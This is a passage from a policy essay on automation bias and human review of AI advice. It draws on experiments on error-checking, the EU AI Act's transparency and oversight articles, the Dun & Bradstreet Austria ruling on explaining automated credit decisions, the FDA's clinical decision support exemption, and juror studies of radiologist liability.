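Professionals often have to check quickly. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the AI regularly, accuracy under the time limit fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the AI was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. The limit did not detectably change how well people told right advice from wrong, but they did this poorly even with unlimited time, accepting 80.3% of the right advice and 74.6% of the wrong.

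Shaw and Nave tested time pressure and feedback in separate experiments, so we don't know whether feedback would still help people working to a deadline. Research that didn't involve AI gives some reason to remove deadlines before adding pauses. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* found that making people decide quickly clearly made their decisions worse, but it found only equivocal evidence that making them slow down helped a little.

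People check less when there is more to check, even without a deadline. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that received any human review fell as AI produced more of them. Software can make this worse. According to *Think Before You Accept* (2026), most commercial AI writing tools let users accept suggestions in batches by default. Making people decide on each suggestion separately would be easy to implement, but reviewing would take longer, and time is already short.

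An organisation with too much to read might let a second AI judge the arguments instead. Carro and colleagues tried this with eight models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, and made no significant difference to the other six. An organisation would therefore have to test its chosen judge before relying on it.

It is probably hardest to keep people checking during long runs of correct advice, and these experiments barely test that. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who describe people scrutinising automated aids less as they come to trust them. But Marcoccia and colleagues' participants answered six questions, Shaw and Nave's solved about seven puzzles, and Buçinca and colleagues' judged 24 meals. The AI was wrong at least a quarter of the time in all of these experiments. A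 doctor whose program is wrong once in 100 cases might go a week without seeing a mistake, and a design that kept her alert for 24 cases might not do so for 2,000.

Field studies could settle this, but they seldom observe checking directly. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a field experiment with Boston Consulting Group consultants measured how much they relied on AI, but not whether they verified its output. A study by He and colleagues could count reviews, but not the errors those reviews caught. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw says that showing people a ready-made AI answer in the laboratory is different from letting them decide when to consult a live assistant. Buçinca's and Bo's teams used ready-made answers.

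A hospital could measure how well doctors check an AI program's answers by planting errors. Suppose a doctor sees 100 cases a week and the program gets one wrong. The hospital adds two wrong answers a week and corrects them before anyone acts on them. The doctor now gets three wrong answers a week instead of one and quickly learns about two of them, which gives her feedback and a reason to stay alert. After 30 weeks, the hospital can also estimate *d*, the share of errors that a check catches, which it needs to apply the rule for when to check. If she caught 30 of the 60 planted errors, the true share is probably between 37% and 63%. The estimate would apply to the program's real mistakes only if the planted ones were just as hard to spot.

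## What the law asks of transparency and human review

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively, but its article on human oversight sets no minimum for the share of mistakes those people must catch. A hospital can measure that share by planting errors and counting how many its doctors catch. European data protection law and American rules on medical software also rely heavily on people being able to understand an output. The experiments cast doubt on whether understanding an output is enough to catch its errors, although that is not the law's only purpose in giving people explanations.

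### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that the Act treats as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, comes under a separate annex. The Act calls the company that develops a system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". If a bank buys a program to screen loan applications, the seller is usually the provider and the bank is the deployer.

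Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text as lawmakers amended it in July 2026. Under Article 13, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and what could foreseeably change its accuracy. They need to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", and results for particular groups only "when appropriate".

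Article 13 therefore requires accuracy figures but not explanations. This puts it closer to the view that trust should rest on tested reliability than to the view that people should be able to check each answer. It shares the first view's weakness, because a loan officer can't work out which refusals to doubt from an accuracy figure in a manual.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act also names automation bias and requires that they be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a modest goal, because people might learn to ignore even a useful reminder, as Bo and colleagues expected.

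The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The second reviewer catches additional false matches only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. For example, if each would confirm 40% of false matches, both will confirm only 16% if their mistakes are independent, but still 40% if they are always misled by the same resemblances.

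Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The person must believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A patient whose doctor followed a faulty diagnostic program could not normally use Article 86, because medical devices are not in Annex III.

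The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of these duties. According to the National Law Review, it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply.

| Provision | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
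| Article 86 | Annex III uses, except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but probably later in practice |

The date for Article 86 is uncertain because the amendment does not list it among the postponed provisions but does postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly or if they are meant for use by public authorities. The deadline for systems meant for public authorities is 2 August 2030. Article 86 therefore seems to have little to apply to before December 2027. Dziennik.pl's *Algorytm odmówił pracy, kredytu lub świadczenia?* (2026), a Polish guide for people turned down by an algorithm, points out that until then they may have rights under data protection, consumer, credit or employment law.

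### What a credit agency must tell the person it scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her by automated means as not creditworthy enough.

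When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, it gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information showed that she had very good credit, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract. The agency argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more.

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so the agency could not comply by handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation. The main purpose is to let people exercise their GDPR rights to give their view of an automated decision and contest it.

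The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, so a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not be enough. The Court also required the agency to explain any difference between the real result and the one it had given CK.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The bank in the earlier example could tell Ms Novak, whose debt payments take 40% of her income, that it would have approved her loan if they had taken 34%. A regulator could test this claim by rerunning her application with that figure, whereas a statement that her debts "leave little margin" is harder to test. But the bank would choose which change to describe, and its claim about her debts could be true even if changing her name to Baker would also have led to approval.

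CK may still be unable to check whether an explanation is faithful. The Vienna court's expert had proposed giving her the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not require this. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A specialist at the regulator may be better able than CK to check the explanation, but only if somebody brings the case and the regulator has time to look.

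The ruling covers decisions that software makes without human involvement, so companies might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each decision. An earlier judgment makes that harder. In 2023 the Court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Dziennik.pl notes that an employee's formal approval does not necessarily count as real human involvement. A bank whose staff overrode the score in only two of 10,000 cases would probably struggle to show that they had made the decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids some of this difficulty because it also covers decisions that people make using an AI's output.

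### The US exemption for software that doctors can review

In the United States, the legibility of a program's recommendations can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the exempt programs "non-device" software.

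To qualify, a program must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information about a patient or from other sources. It must help health professionals prevent, diagnose or treat disease. Its makers must also intend professionals to be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the program. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes this last criterion.

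A program that suggests dengue based on a patient's notes might therefore be exempt from regulation. A program that diagnoses moles from photographs would generally be subject to regulation, even if it gave clear explanations for its diagnoses. The same applies to software for patients, according to the training organisation CITI Program.

The FDA recommends that software makers state a program's intended use, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, as the law firm Frier Levitt explains. Most of this information describes the program in general and doesn't help a doctor check a particular diagnosis.

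The FDA also considers how much time the doctor has. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that under the current guidance, software for time-critical decisions may fail the independent-review criterion. This makes sense, because stopping to check the software does more harm when time is short. But the FDA has not defined "time-critical", and the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many healthcare settings. It is unclear, for example, whether a decision about a feverish patient in an emergency department would count.

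The exemption replaces the regulator's review with the doctor's. Developers have a strong incentive to add reasons to a program if this keeps it outside device regulation, and the criterion depends on what they intend the reasons to do. As Hooper Lundy quotes it, the criterion does not require evidence that doctors who read the reasons catch more mistakes. Clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did not reliably catch biased predictions even with explanations, so relying on the doctor's review could leave some patients less protected than lawmakers assumed.

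The case for the exemption is reasonable. Doctors have always used textbooks that no regulator approved, and fully reviewing every program that reminds them of a guideline would be expensive and delay useful tools. The comparison with textbooks is weaker when a program names a diagnosis for a particular patient, because the program has then applied general knowledge to that patient, which a doctor using a textbook has to do herself.

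### How human review can excuse a weak system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

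Suppose an agency uses a program to decide 10,000 benefit claims, and the program gets 1,000 wrong. Legislators approved the program because officials would review every decision, expecting them to catch 90% of the mistakes. If the officials catch only 20%, 800 people receive the wrong decision instead of 100. The legislators might have rejected the program had they known this, so the promise of review can make matters worse even though the reviews correct 200 mistakes.

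Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed kind of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead. The experiments on over-reliance support the demand for evidence, since people's ability to catch errors varied so much with the task and with how the AI's answer was shown to them. The experiments don't show that oversight is always useless, because people in several studies rejected a substantial share of wrong advice. An agency could measure whether its own staff do the same.

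### Reasons as a way to contest a decision

Most of the experiments in this debate measure whether reasons improve the first decision. Defenders of a right to explanation can reply that reasons also let the person affected, such as a loan applicant, challenge the decision afterwards, even if they didn't help the loan officer make it. The Court of Justice said in CK's case that the right's main purpose is to allow such challenges.

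Experiments could miss this benefit. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them because of mistakes in their records. Its loan officers make the same decisions whether or not its lending program gives reasons. Without reasons, most of the 50 don't know what to dispute, so five appeal and one succeeds. With reasons, 20 appeal and 15 succeed, many by showing that the bank had the wrong income or somebody else's debts. An experiment on the loan officers would find no benefit, although 14 more people got a fair decision.

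Reasons also help outsiders hold an organisation to account. If a bank tells Ms Novak in a letter that debt payments of 40% are too high and tells Mr Baker in another that the same figure is acceptable, a regulator with both letters can ask it to explain the difference. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority that supervises the market. Providers of high-risk systems must also keep the automatically generated records they control, normally for at least six months. If an applicant complains after a year, those records might no longer exist.

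This defence has limits. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes German research that found that people cannot tell from the most popular explanation methods whether the decision about them was wrong. It also mentions a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". An explanation doesn't always have to prove the decision wrong, since an applicant may only need to learn which fact to dispute. But if the stated reasons leave out what drove the decision, she may dispute the wrong thing.

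A persuasive explanation of a wrong refusal may lead a person to give up when a refusal without reasons would have made her angry enough to appeal. Experiments are therefore also needed to test whether explanations increase successful challenges, and they would have to study the people who were refused as well as the staff who use the AI. An appeal must also go to someone with the time and authority to change the decision. If that official consults the same program, the applicant may just get the same answer again.

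### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules an AI

Courts can also hold professionals to account, and the prospect of a lawsuit may change how professionals use an AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a 2026 experiment in which 282 people acted as jurors in an invented case. In the case, an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that is dangerous for people with bleeding in the brain, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

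Among participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% found that he had breached his duty of care. Among those told that he had read it without the AI and then again with it, 53% found a breach. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase from 53% to nearly 75% is about 41%.

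The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, despite seeing the AI's correct warning. Jurors apparently gave him credit for the extra reading. That may have been reasonable, but the evidence that this order improves accuracy is mixed, and a radiologist could make the first reading a brief glance. A hospital might then get much of the legal protection without reducing errors, which is close to Green's worry about human oversight. Bernstein, one of the researchers, also told AJMC (2026) that practices would have to weigh longer reading times against lower liability.

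An earlier experiment by the same team compared cases with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 56.3% of participants sided with the patient when a radiologist missed a brain bleed without AI, and 50% when the AI had missed it too, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that it hurt the radiologist's defence when the AI had found the bleed.

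These results suggest how liability could push professionals to agree with an AI. Suppose that wrongly dismissing a flag does ten times as much harm as wrongly accepting one. A radiologist who cared only about her patients would dismiss a flag if she thought the chance of a real bleed was below about 9%. Now suppose she weighs each harm by the chance that jurors would blame her for it, which is 75% for a bleed she dismissed and 25% for a false alarm she accepted. She would then dismiss a flag only if she thought the chance of a bleed was below about 3%. With two readings and a 53% chance of blame for a dismissed bleed, the threshold would be about 4.5%. In either case, when she put the chance of a bleed between the lower threshold and 9%, she would accept the flag even though she believed that dismissing it would be better for her patients.

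Jurors also see an unrepresentative selection of cases, because nobody sues over a false alarm that a radiologist correctly dismissed. If an AI flags 100 scans and only five show a bleed, a radiologist might correctly dismiss the 95 false alarms and miss one real bleed. In court she would look like someone who had ignored a correct warning. Telling jurors how reliable the AI is could correct this impression. In the earlier experiment, when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half the participants sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

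The idea that liability pushes radiologists to agree with AI remains an inference, since the participants judged invented cases and nobody measured whether radiologists changed their decisions. Many real claims also settle before a jury hears them. Liability could instead discourage agreement if an AI recommended an unusual treatment, because a doctor who followed it and harmed the patient might have trouble defending her choice. But where agreeing with the AI looks safer in court, a doctor has a reason to accept its advice regardless of whether it is right.
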